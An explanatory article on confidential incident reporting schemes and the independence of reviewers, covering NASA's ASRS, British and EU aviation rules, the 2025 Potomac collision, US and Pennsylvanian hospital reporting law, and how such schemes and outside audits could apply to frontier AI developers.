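# Confidential incident reporting for AI failures and the independence of reviewers

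## What is confidential incident reporting, and what makes a reviewer independent?

Confidential incident reporting lets people who work with dangerous technology, such as pilots, nurses and train drivers, report failures to a body outside their own chain of command. That body knows who sent each report but keeps the name to itself, works out why the failure happened and warns others who might repeat it. Aviation has used such schemes since the 1970s (the US Aviation Safety Reporting System was among the earliest), Britain's railways have used them since 1996, and several national health services run their own. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now have serious failures too, and the first people to notice them are often the company's own staff.

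In this field, an incident is an event in which a system failed and caused harm or broke a safety limit. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, either by luck or because somebody stepped in. Near misses are well suited to reporting schemes. Leape and Abookire (2005) point out in *WHO Draft Guidelines for Adverse Event Reporting and Learning Systems* that the reporter has no blame or lawsuit to fear and may even deserve praise for catching the problem. They also acknowledge that people usually study near misses on the assumption, which nobody had proved, that they have the same underlying causes as real accidents.

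One argument for sending reports to an outside body uses an example from intensive care. Somebody connects an oxygen tube to a patient's intravenous line, and air enters the bloodstream. The hospital investigates, finds that the connectors are similar and the lights were dim, and orders staff to label all tubing, which is a cumbersome and weak fix. If other hospitals report similar events to the same national body, the pattern can justify requiring manufacturers to make connectors that do not fit each other, which one hospital could not achieve alone.

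### One report in five steps

Suppose an engineer at a frontier AI developer opens the logs on a Monday morning. Over the weekend the company was testing an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, on machines that should have had no internet connection. Because of a mistyped firewall rule they had one for about forty hours. The agent did nothing with it. The engineer fixes the rule and tells her manager, who would rather not discuss it until after the product launch. She decides to report the near miss to an outside body. (The engineer, the company and the body are all invented.)

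Whether she can do so depends on who may send reports. Some schemes take them only from organisations, others from individual staff, and a few from patients or anyone else. *To Err Is Human* (2000), a landmark report on medical error from the US Institute of Medicine, found merit in the first two kinds. A report from an organisation shows some commitment to fixing the problem, and a report from an individual includes what frontline staff know. The engineer needs a scheme that accepts reports from individuals, because her company was not going to send one.

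Her report then goes to a receiver that is neither her employer nor a regulator. Leape and Abookire say reporting can succeed only if the receiver is independent of any authority that can punish the reporter or the organisation. They also say a government that runs both the receiver and such an authority has to keep a firewall between them. Otherwise, they expect people to report only the errors they cannot hide.

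In the invented case, one analyst learns the reporter's name, whereas with an anonymous report even the receiver does not know who sent it. Anonymity prevents follow-up, though it may sound safer. CIRAS's *Confidential vs anonymous reporting* explains that in the British railway scheme only the analysts know the reporter's identity, so they can ring back with questions, relay the company's response and put the reporter's further questions to the company. Leape and Abookire record that the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, which collects reports of medication errors in the United States, called more than half of its reporters for further details. In the invented case, the analyst would want to ask whether anyone had copied the faulty rule to other machines.

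The analyst also de-identifies the report by removing anything that would show who sent it or whom it concerns. Deleting the name may not be enough, because if only three people could read those logs, the date alone might give the engineer away. Transparency International's *Open, confidential or anonymous reporting?* also warns that confidentiality gets harder to keep as more people learn of a report. So the analyst goes through the details with her and takes out the weekend, the product and the team. CIRAS destroys the identifying details it holds once a case closes. Some schemes keep even less. SKYbrary's *National Confidential Reporting Schemes* (2025), an aviation safety reference article, describes a form whose identifying part goes back to the sender, so the scheme has no record of it.

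Somebody then has to judge what the report means. Leape and Abookire call for experts who understand the circumstances and are trained to recognise underlying causes in the system. The typing error is the obvious cause here, but an expert would ask why it could open the network and why nothing raised an alarm for forty hours. Quite a few of the people able to answer will have worked for a frontier developer, possibly this one.

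The system sends different information to different recipients. The company gets the concern without the engineer's name, and the analyst passes its reply back to the engineer. Other developers get a short alert telling them to check the firewall rules on their own test machines. Leape and Abookire rate responding to reports as more important than collecting them, because a report improves nothing if nobody responds to it.

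### Three things it is not

People often confuse a report like the engineer's with other messages that carry similar news under quite different rules.

One kind of report is the incident notice that a company owes a government. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, defines incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated authority that a qualifying incident has occurred. A defined event triggers the notice, a law or order usually requires it, and the information flows one way. The weekend connection might well fall below the threshold, and then the government wouldn't be told. The Forum thinks voluntary channels suit near misses better and worries that broad mandates would make useful reports harder to find.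 That preference is convenient for its members, who would have to file the notices, but it isn't obviously wrong, since the Institute of Medicine's committee also wanted a narrow list of events that must be reported.

Whistleblowing is the disclosure of wrongdoing by someone inside an organisation to a board, a regulator or a journalist. The engineer isn't accusing anybody of wrongdoing, which affects her legal position. Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* reported on a June 2024 open letter in which current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind called ordinary whistleblower protections insufficient. They said these protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. A mistyped firewall rule probably breaks no law. If her manager ordered her to delete the logs, reporting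 that order might make her a whistleblower.

Software flaws are typically disclosed by someone outside the company, such as a researcher who finds a way to make a released product misbehave and tells the maker. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines "flaw" broadly, as any conditions or behaviour that allow a breach of a safety or security policy, whether or not harm has followed. It compares 12 systems that take reports about AI, run by developers, security coordinators and incident databases. Only 3 let the reporter stay anonymous. The forms ranged from 7 fields to 53, and recipients seldom shared reports, so a researcher who found a flaw affecting several companies had to report it several times. The developers' own forms would not help the engineer anyway, because her report would go to the employer she is trying to get around.

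### Learning and accountability

The invented scheme is a learning system, meaning that it exists to find and spread safety lessons and has no power to punish. In an accountability system, the body that receives reports can impose discipline or fines or remove a licence. This difference in purpose shapes nearly every other feature of a system. According to the Institute of Medicine, accountability systems are mandatory, deal with death and serious harm, receive reports mostly from organisations and may publish what they learn. Learning systems are generally voluntary, cover near misses, also take reports from frontline staff and tend to keep them confidential.

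The committee thought the two purposes "not incompatible" in concept but hard to satisfy at the same time. Leape and Abookire explain that an organisation facing sanctions hesitates to report anything it can conceal, and since most of its reports get no response, it comes to see reporting as "all risk and no gain". The engineer's employer would reason the same way, because a body that can fine it could use a frank account of the firewall rule as evidence. Colorado's mandatory programme for health facilities received 17 reports in its first two years. Ten years later it received more than 1,000, and New York's received roughly 20,000 a year, so mandatory programmes can eventually collect many reports. But states learned less from them, since few combined the reports or looked for general trends, and many blamed a lack of resources.

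The committee still supported accountability. It thought requests for confidentiality and protection from liability were inappropriate for deaths and serious injuries, because the public has a right to know about unsafe conditions. It recommended separate systems for accountability and learning. Leape and Abookire are a little more hopeful about combining them. They think one system can balance the two aims, and that an accountability body is also a learning system if it investigates properly and shares its lessons, though they observe that most systems concentrate on one aim. Both views rest on experience and interviews, and the Institute of Medicine noted that few, if any, of the state programmes had been rigorously evaluated.

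### Five tests of independence

Leape and Abookire call a reporting system independent if it is separate from anyone who could punish, which protects the person who reports. The expert who judges the report also needs to be independent of the company under review. That independence depends on five separate questions: who employs the reviewer, who pays them, who controls access to the evidence, who can edit or block the findings, and what personal and career ties the reviewer has to the company.

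Employment is the easiest to check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, considers a company's internal audit team not independent enough, even if the team has some distance from the people who build the products. Reporting channels can have the same problem. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI's whistleblowing channels ran through its legal team, which would also have had to respond on the company's behalf.

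*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment on auditors' financial independence in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. The researchers worked with the state regulator and left 240 plants under this arrangement. For another 233, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool, had independent engineers repeat a fifth of the readings and, in the second year, added a bonus for accuracy. Auditors under the old arrangement reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when the true figure was 59%. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at once, and they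 reported more truthfully under the new one.

The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much the money alone contributed. A second engineer can also repeat a pollution reading, but deciding whether an AI company handled a near miss badly takes judgement. That makes it much harder to catch a reviewer who favours a client.

A reviewer whom the company neither employs nor pays still depends on what it lets her see. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, write that AI companies control the terms whether they invite outside evaluators or pay them. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), developers who control an evaluator's access, notes or records can undermine the assessment, and restrictive terms can stop the evaluator from following up an unexpected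 finding. Whoever supplies the computers and the access to the model can also limit a reviewer's independence. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, studied twelve African projects that evaluated AI and found that researchers who designed the tests but did not control the infrastructure never had more than partial independence. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors count an unjustified refusal of access against the company.

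Control over the findings is trickier because some editing is legitimate, such as when a company points out a wrong date in a draft. The concern is that a company could have a passage removed without readers knowing. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes letting the company comment at fixed points and including its responses, where appropriate, in the final audit record, so that readers can see what it objected to and how the auditors dealt with it.

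A conflict of interest usually means a tie of money, career, loyalty or friendship that could sway a reviewer's judgement. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, evaluators may come to soften their findings because they depend on the developer for future work or grow close to its staff.

A reviewer can pass one of these tests and fail the next. Suppose a non-profit investigates the weekend connection with its own staff and a foundation's money. It passes on employment and pay, but fails on evidence and findings, because the company picks which logs to hand over and the contract lets it remove anything it considers commercially sensitive. Suppose instead that the company hires a consultancy, gives it all the logs and gives up any control over publication. The consultancy fails on pay but passes on evidence and findings. It would probably produce the more useful account of this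 near miss, though perhaps a gently worded one if it hoped for more work. Adan and colleagues make a similar point about evaluators who can publish freely but rely on precarious infrastructure, or who have ample resources but face restrictions on their findings. They don't let strength in one respect make up for weakness in another.

Ties are the hardest of the five to get rid of, because the field is small. Many of the people who understand frontier AI systems well enough to review them hold shares in the companies that build them, and those who have left can't always sell quickly, since many of the companies are private. They also review one another's work and share past employers, funders, teachers or friends. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that excluding every shareholder could leave too few qualified auditors. Rules elsewhere often treat an audit firm's independence as threatened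 when one client provides 10% or 15% of its annual fees. With so few frontier developers to audit, a specialist firm could also find it hard to stay within that limit.

As a compromise, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes stricter independence rules for lead auditors than for the rest of the team. Lead auditors should hold no direct shares in the company, while other team members may hold shares if they disclose them. People who recently left the company could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task if a long cooling-off period would rule out too many of them. A lead auditor might then be in charge in name only, with a subcontractor doing all the real work. To address this risk, the paper suggests requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, a rule that has improved results in financial auditing.

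## How does aviation take pilots' reports out of the regulator's hands?

In the United States, pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, which has no power to fine them or suspend their licences. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has both powers, pays for the scheme, but its own regulations bar it from using the reports in enforcement. The two agencies agreed on this arrangement after a crash in 1974, six weeks after another airline's crew had narrowly avoided a similar one.

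### The approach to Dulles

On 1 December 1974, crosswinds at Washington National Airport forced Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 to divert to nearby Dulles. Controllers cleared the Boeing 727 for its approach, and the crew discussed how low the clearance let them go. They descended to 1,800 feet, the minimum for a later stretch of the approach but too low for the one they were on. The aircraft hit a ridge about 25 nautical miles west of the airport, killing all 92 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, traced the early descent to a chart that showed the altitude restrictions poorly and to confusion over air traffic terminology, as NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996) recounts.

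The investigators also learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and had barely cleared the mountain. The crew reported it through United's new internal programme for anonymous safety reports, and United warned its other pilots about the approach. *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* adds that other airlines heard nothing.

By NASA's account, both United and the FAA knew of the near miss. But nobody had an accepted way of getting such a warning quickly to every airline that flew the route, so the FAA's knowledge did not help TWA's pilots.

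The NTSB recommended an incident reporting system, and the FAA set one up in the spring of 1975. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), if anyone involved in a violation reported it within five days, the agency would waive disciplinary action against everyone involved, except for reckless operation, gross negligence, wilful misconduct, crimes and accidents. But the reports went to an office at the FAA's own headquarters, and reporters who wanted anonymity had to request it using a box on the form, which offered it only "to the extent permitted by law".

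The FAA learned from an earlier scheme for reporting near collisions that people's willingness to report depended largely on whether the agency could protect their names. According to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association article *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA concluded that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program". In August 1975 it signed an agreement that handed the reports to NASA, whose researchers designed a system that would be voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. In its first quarter, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, it received 1,464 reports and sent out 130 alert bulletins, and the FAA and others responded to 108 of them.

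### What NASA does with a report

Suppose a captain mishears a controller and climbs 400 feet past her assigned altitude, without coming close to another aircraft. She fills in NASA's ASRS form for pilots, online or on postage-paid paper. Controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and drone operators have their own forms, and anyone else may report too. If she has already reported the mistake to her airline's safety programme, the airline can pass a copy to NASA.

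An analyst first checks the report for information that NASA will not keep confidential. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the advisory circular that sets the current terms, NASA sends information about crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and information about accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the names still attached. NASA tells people not to submit such reports. The captain's report involves neither a crime nor an accident, so it stays in the system.

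The captain's name and contact details are on an identification strip. While NASA has the strip, an analyst can phone her with questions. NASA then stamps it with the time and returns it to her, keeping no copy. After that, NASA cannot reveal who she is, and she can use the strip to prove that she filed. But NASA also cannot ask her further questions or, unlike the British railway scheme CIRAS, tell her what came of her report.

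The analysts also de-identify the report. They are active and retired pilots, along with retired controllers and mechanics, so they know which details would identify a crew. They merge reports about the same event and code each one so researchers can search for it.

If a report points to a hazard that should be fixed, ASRS sends an alert to an organisation with the authority to fix it. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) gives a total of more than 8,150 alerts since 1976. ASRS sent 36 in February 2026, of which 13 concerned airport facilities or procedures and 8 concerned air traffic control. The recipient decides what to do, because ASRS does not verify or validate reports and cannot order anyone to act on them.

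Other reports reach people through a public database and a monthly newsletter, *CALLBACK*, which prints excerpts and is read over 1.5 million times a year. Fewer than 20% of submitted reports enter the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*, which explain how to use the data.

### What the pilot is promised

The protection comes partly from a regulation and partly from an FAA circular. Section 91.25 of Title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, headed *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, bars the FAA from using reports submitted to NASA, "or information derived therefrom", in any enforcement action. The only exception is information about accidents or criminal offences, which the programme excludes. In the circular, the FAA says that it will not ask NASA for reports and that NASA will not release them.

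This does not stop the FAA from learning about the captain's climb in some other way. The controller may have reported it, or the radar record may show it. The FAA can then open a case on that evidence, and here she needs the second part, the waiver. Even if the FAA finds that she broke a rule, it will impose neither a civil penalty nor a suspension of her certificate, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate;
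- it involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal a lack of qualification or competence;
- the FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years;
- she can prove that she sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it.

The finding can still go on a pilot's record, so calling the scheme "immunity" overstates it. The waiver appears only in the FAA's 2021 circular, and the FAA writes there that the circular's contents lack the force of law. Air traffic controllers covered by a separate FAA reporting programme have their own terms. NASA still cited both the regulation and the circular in April 2026.

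The current promise is in some ways meaner than the one the FAA made in 1975.

| | FAA programme, 1975 | ASRS today |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver | FAA | NASA |
| Names | Protected on written request, as far as the law allows | Removed from all reports except those on accidents and crimes |
| Time limit | 5 days | 10 days |
| Waiver covers | Everyone involved in the violation | The person who filed |
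| What the FAA waives | Disciplinary action | Civil penalty and suspension, but not the finding |

In 1975, one crew member could protect the whole cockpit with one form, whereas today each crew member has to file. Pilots still send ASRS far more reports than it received in its early years, which suggests that sending reports to NASA instead of the FAA did more for their trust than a broad waiver would have. This is only an inference, since the FAA's own programme lasted about a year and had little time to attract regular users.

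### Who pays for it

SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* (2024) describes the system as largely funded by the FAA, the regulator it is meant to keep information from.

The system is largely independent in most other respects. The analysts do not work for the FAA. They get reports directly from the people who file them, so the FAA cannot choose what the analysts see. NASA sets the programme's policy, although an advisory committee that includes the FAA and the NTSB meets to assess it. According to NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, ASRS takes proposed changes to that committee before making them.

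A budget cut would hardly affect the captain, because the returned strip and the regulation protect her, and the FAA still wouldn't get her name. The money matters more for what happens to the findings. The FAA runs the country's air traffic control as well as regulating airlines and pilots, so some of the alerts it pays for criticise its own work. It could shrink the programme without breaching anyone's confidentiality by funding fewer analysts. ASRS has run continuously for 50 years, which is evidence against the most pessimistic view, but that doesn't show it has had enough money to read every report closely. In its first quarter of operation it issued about one alert for every 11 reports. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued about one alert for every 250. The counts could mean that pilots now mostly report familiar problems that need no alert, or that staff have less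 time for each report.

Charging the airlines instead would probably be worse, because the scheme would then depend on the companies whose failures appear in the reports. A dedicated levy or a long-term grant would remove the yearly temptation, though someone in government would still have to approve it.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain put its scheme outside government. CHIRP, the Confidential Human Factors Incident Reporting Programme, began taking reports from pilots and controllers in 1982 and has belonged to a charitable trust since the 1990s. Its staff know who has reported, and with the reporter's consent they take the concern to the airline or to the Civil Aviation Authority, the British regulator. The staff remove identifying details from reports before advisory boards of people from the industry discuss them, and CHIRP publishes a selection with comments in its newsletter,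 *FEEDBACK*.

CHIRP is further from government than ASRS, but it depends almost as much on its regulator for money, because the Civil Aviation Authority funds the aviation programme. It also offers less to a pilot who fears punishment, since a CHIRP report brings no waiver like the American one. It is more useful for taking up a case on someone's behalf, for instance when a crew member has complained to her airline about tiring rosters without result. ASRS is designed to find hazards across a large number of reports, and it could not pursue a rostering dispute once it had returned the strip identifying the reporter.

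The European Union relies on legal duties. Regulation 376/2014 has applied since November 2015, and Britain kept it in its own law after leaving the EU. It requires pilots, controllers, mechanics and certain other staff to report, within 72 hours, listed events that may pose a significant risk to safety. Their organisation then has another 72 hours to notify the national authority. If the organisation identifies a risk, it must send a preliminary analysis within 30 days of the notification and should normally finish the analysis within three months. Airlines and governments must also run voluntary systems for events outside the list.

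The European system requires a follow-up, with deadlines, which the American circular does not. It is less strict about who receives the reports. Each country chooses an authority, which may be the aviation regulator itself, the accident investigator or another independent body. The regulation tries to make this safe by forbidding governments to record personal details in the national database, and forbidding employers to penalise staff on the basis of a report except in cases such as wilful misconduct.

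The European regulation gives reporters limited protection against the state. Governments must refrain from proceedings over unpremeditated or inadvertent violations that they learned of only because somebody reported them, and national criminal law still applies. If radar had also recorded the captain's 400 feet, a European authority could proceed on the radar evidence. In the United States the FAA could proceed as well, but her strip would spare her the fine or suspension. The regulation also protects a European mechanic against her employer, which the American waiver doesn't do because it only limits the FAA.

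The United States also requires some reports. Controllers must file a mandatory occurrence report when, for example, aircraft lose their required separation. The ASRS form doesn't replace these duties.

### What fifty years of reports can show

People use the system. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) records a rise from about 3,000 reports a year to 32,000, and NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. Confidentiality seems to have held. The FAA writes that there has been no breach under NASA's management. The FAA is not a neutral source, but pilots who had been exposed would have every reason to complain.

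The number of reports is poor evidence of how dangerous flying is. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) runs a voluntary reporting programme for 292 member organisations, and its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) shows monthly reports falling from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. The foundation suggested that the cause might be better weather, lighter traffic, better training and compliance, or fewer people bothering to report. Nobody can tell from the count alone which of these caused the fall.

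Voluntary data are also skewed by who files and why. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent just over half of the reports ASRS received in February 2026 and mechanics sent 3%, but that share is a poor measure of how often mechanics make mistakes. The waiver probably adds another bias, because a pilot has a stronger reason to file within 10 days if she suspects that a controller noticed her error than if she is sure nobody did. Some people file nothing because they never knew that another aircraft was close.

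The evidence that the reports prevent accidents is weaker than the enthusiasm for them suggests. NASA says ASRS contributed considerably to the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bans non-essential talk during critical phases of flight, and played a part in the origins of the collision-avoidance equipment that airliners now carry. These claims are plausible, but they come from the agency that runs the system. NASA also concedes that the number of accidents prevented is unknowable. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and navigation equipment have also improved.

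It is easier to study a case where the reports existed and the accident happened anyway.

### The warnings at Washington National

On the night of 29 January 2025, PSA Airlines Flight 5342, a regional jet, collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The jet was about to land at Washington National, the airport Flight 514 had been unable to reach 50 years before. The helicopter had been flying along Route 4, which followed the river's east bank beneath the approach to runway 33. The NTSB calculated in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) that a helicopter over the shoreline at 200 feet, the route's maximum altitude, would pass about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal glide path.

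Pilots and controllers had been reporting close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport for years. The NTSB counted them in several systems, over different periods.

| System | Who reports | Period | Close calls | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines' voluntary programmes | Mostly pilots | 2020–2024 | 85 | 17.9 |
| Mandatory occurrence reports | Controllers | 2013–2024 | 90 | 8.2 |
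| FAA voluntary programme | Controllers | 2011–2023 | 26 | 2.1 |
| ASRS | Anyone in aviation | 1988–2024 | 33 | 0.9 |
| Army near-miss reports | Army personnel | 2019–2025 | 0 | 0 |

NASA probably received more reports than the 33 in ASRS, because few submissions are added to the database. In one report, from April 2024, a crew said their collision-avoidance equipment had warned them about a helicopter some 300 feet below. Air traffic control had not mentioned the helicopter, and the pilot suggested better separation between landing aircraft and helicopters on the river. Another report, from July 2015, described a near miss between a helicopter and an aeroplane on a circling approach to runway 33.

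Between October 2021 and December 2024, radar recorded 15,214 occasions when an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. That count includes many encounters in which one pilot could see the other aircraft and was keeping clear of it, so the gap between it and the 33 reports doesn't show that pilots kept quiet. If the limit is 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically, the count drops to 85, or about 26 a year. The NTSB thought it reasonable to conclude that people had reported more than 18 close calls a year. On that comparison, the reporting systems picked up a good deal of the danger.

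The FAA had both kinds of information but did not combine them. Its software flagged 874 encounters around the airport for review between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers classed none of them as near midair collisions, and according to one FAA manager, the reviewers did not normally look up the voluntary reports. The first estimates of close encounters given to investigators were also unreliable. As Price (2026) told the board in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, these estimates, which came from the data programme that the FAA runs with the industry, conflicted with later ones, and the NTSB formed a separate group to resolve the differences.

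The airline, PSA, required its pilots to report any instruction to climb or descend from their collision-avoidance equipment, but the equipment does not issue those instructions below 900 feet, where an aircraft landing on runway 33 would meet a helicopter on Route 4. PSA also had no access to the FAA's radar analysis, and it saw no heightened risk of a collision with helicopters.

The Army brigade's pilots filed no hazard reports in the year before the collision. Fear doesn't seem to explain this, since the NTSB found a generally non-punitive climate in which people felt able to raise concerns with their commanders. The pilots gave no reasons. Research suggests that other pilots are deterred by the effort of filing, worry about consequences, and doubt that a report will change anything. Antonio Cortés, a human factors consultant quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, thinks the belief that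 a report will lead to action often matters more than any other influence.

The tower's controllers had good grounds for such doubts. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in 2013 near the site of the 2025 accident, they formed a working group, which proposed moving or removing that section of Route 4. FAA management did not adopt the proposal, and members of the group recalled getting little explanation. They also asked the FAA to mark collision hotspots on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, saying that "hotspots" was a term for movement on the ground. The controllers had raised these concerns through their own employer as identifiable experts, not confidentially.

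The NTSB's probable cause included the FAA's failure to regularly review helicopter routes and the available data, and its failure to act on recommendations to reduce the risk. The independence of ASRS could not have made up for these failures. NASA can protect a reporter from the FAA and send the FAA an alert, but the FAA had designed the route, run the tower and held the data, and it also had to decide whether the route was safe. A confidential channel adds little when the only body able to fix a problem can ignore warnings about it without giving a reason.

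An FAA air traffic safety specialist would not speak to the investigators until her retirement was final. She then described events that should have led to mandatory reports but hadn't. The protections for people who file a form evidently did not reassure everyone who wanted to object to how the FAA was run.

Six weeks after the collision, the FAA removed the section of Route 4 beside the airport from its charts. The NTSB has since recommended that the FAA define close encounters objectively, publish a database of them and promptly notify everyone involved. Helicopter operators had mostly been unaware that their aircraft were setting off collision warnings in airliners, and one changed its procedures once it found out.

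## Who receives hospital safety reports, and what stops them being used against staff?

Most nurses and doctors who report a safety problem report it to their own hospital. Depending on its location, the hospital may then pass the report to a private safety organisation, a state agency or a national database. Few of these recipients are as separate from the regulator as NASA is from the FAA. Medicine therefore relies more than aviation does on statutes that keep reports out of court or forbid employers and regulators to punish the people who file them.

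A single event can illustrate the different arrangements. *Reporting Requirements*, a Patient Safety Authority guide for hospitals in Pennsylvania, gives an example involving a nasogastric tube, which should run through the nose to the stomach. The tube went into the patient's left lung, and an X-ray showed that a little air had leaked into the chest. The patient needed monitoring for breathing trouble but no further treatment. Suppose the nurse who placed the tube wants other hospitals to learn from it.

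### NASA's system for veterans' hospitals

In the early 2000s, a nurse at a US veterans' hospital could send a safety report to NASA. The Department of Veterans Affairs signed an agreement with the agency in May 2000, according to *PSRS Overview* (Connell, 2002). The new Patient Safety Reporting System closely copied ASRS, NASA's aviation reporting system, which Connell directed. Under the plan described in Nextgov's *Caring about safety* (2000), the form would have a detachable section for the nurse's name, like the pilots' form, and an analyst with medical expertise, perhaps a retired physician, would read it. SpaceNews reported that the system was reaching most of the department's facilities in 2002, alongside their internal reporting systems.

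In January 2009, the VA National Center for Patient Safety still listed NASA's reporting service as an additional, external route on a page called *Confidential Reporting Systems*, now archived. Veterans' hospitals have since stopped using the service. They now use an application they share with military hospitals, which the Military Health System's *Defense Health Agency, Veterans Health Administration Collaboration Standardizes Patient Safety Reporting* (2024) describes. On its *Patient Safety Reporting System* page, NASA still offers the service to any private or federal medical facility that makes an arrangement, and states that no reporter's identity has ever got out. NASA does not explain there why the veterans' hospitals stopped using it.

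The design suggests some reasons. A pilot files with NASA partly because the FAA will then waive a fine or suspension, but NASA describes the medical system as confidential and mentions no waiver. The nurse also had an internal system, so reporting to NASA meant filling in a second form. And NASA removed the hospital's name along with hers, so her ward could not use the report to fix anything. None of this is proof, and a budget cut would explain the facts equally well.

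### The American privilege

For hospitals in general, Congress chose to protect safety reports by law rather than rely on a single trusted organization to receive them. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 created Patient Safety Organizations (PSOs), mostly private bodies that hospitals join by choice. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a federal research agency, keeps the official list of PSOs, and the law restricts who may own one.

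The nurse would file her report in her hospital's own system. Safety staff there would investigate and send the result to the PSO. PSOs analyse reports from many hospitals together and send back recommendations, according to *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) by the Office of Inspector General, the watchdog of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). AHRQ publishes standard definitions and forms so that hospitals record the same kind of event, such as a misplaced tube, in the same way.

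The Act protects what it calls patient safety work product, which includes the reports and analyses a hospital prepares to send to a PSO, the hospital's own deliberations within that process, and the PSO's findings. This material is privileged, so a court generally cannot order anyone to hand it over or admit it as evidence, and a state licensing board cannot use it to discipline the nurse. The Act also bars the hospital from punishing her for reporting in good faith. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses the material risks a civil penalty.

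The Act also leaves a good deal open to courts and regulators:

- The patient's medical record, the bills and any other original record stay outside the privilege. A lawyer can obtain the X-ray report and question the nurse under oath about what she did.
- Hospitals still owe regulators every report that other laws require, and sending the information to a PSO does not discharge that duty.
- In a criminal case, a judge can examine the material in private and release it if it contains evidence of a crime that the court cannot reasonably get elsewhere.
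- An employee whose hospital punished her for reporting can use it in a claim against the hospital.

Hospitals and injured patients have fought in court over which safety reports are privileged. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), the estate of a woman who had died after back surgery asked for the hospital's report on what had happened. The surgeons argued that the report was privileged because it was part of the hospital's patient safety organization (PSO) system. Kentucky's Supreme Court held that the federal privilege did not cover information that state regulations already required the hospital to record. Federal guidance in 2016 took a similar line, so a careful hospital has to decide before a document is written whether it is meant to meet an outside duty or to go to the PSO, and the nurse writing it can hardly be expected to know which.

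The Act also does not give hospital staff someone independent of their employer to report to. The patient safety organization (PSO) is separate from the regulator, but the first person to read a report works for the hospital, and the hospital's safety staff usually decide what to pass on.

### Pennsylvania's two recipients

A 2002 Pennsylvania law requires hospitals to report safety events, and the type of event determines who receives the report. Hospitals must report a "serious event", meaning a death or an unanticipated injury that requires additional care, to both the state's Department of Health and the Patient Safety Authority. *Medical facility reports and notifications*, HealthInfoLaw's summary of the statute, gives the deadline as 24 hours after the hospital confirms the event. Only the Authority receives reports of events that could have injured the patient but did not, which the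 statute calls "incidents" and which are usually called near misses elsewhere. Reports of infrastructure failures, such as a loss of power, go to the Department.

The Authority is an independent state agency with no licensing powers, and the governor and legislature appoint its board members. It writes in one *Annual report* that, unlike regulators, it analyses reports "solely to better advise facilities". The Department, by contrast, can use a serious event report for licensing and corrective action. Pennsylvania therefore has a learning system that covers both near misses and serious harm, and an accountability system that covers only serious harm. This is close to what the Institute of Medicine's committee wanted, although the committee preferred to keep the two systems separate.

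The nurse's case is hard to classify. The air in the patient's chest is an injury, but it isn't clear that monitoring someone's breathing counts as additional care. If it does, the Department hears about the case and the patient gets a letter. If it doesn't, only the Authority hears about it. The hospital decides, and it has a reason to prefer the second answer. The Authority and the Department issued new joint guidance on the categories in April 2026, according to *2026 Final Updated Guidance for Acute Healthcare Facility Determinations of Reporting Requirements* (2026) from PAMED, the state's medical society. A hospital that fails to report a serious event risks a penalty of $1,000 a day, according to the statute on FindLaw.

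The nurse must tell the hospital within 24 hours. According to Relias Media's *Unique patient safety authority enables sharing of lessons learned*, the hospital must keep a reporting system open day and night, appoint a patient safety officer and refrain from retaliation. If the nurse has reported a serious event internally but thinks the hospital has hidden it, she can report it anonymously to the Authority. The Authority then notifies the hospital, which has 30 days to supply the results of its investigation. If these don't satisfy the Authority, it can carry out its own review and refer the hospital to the Department.

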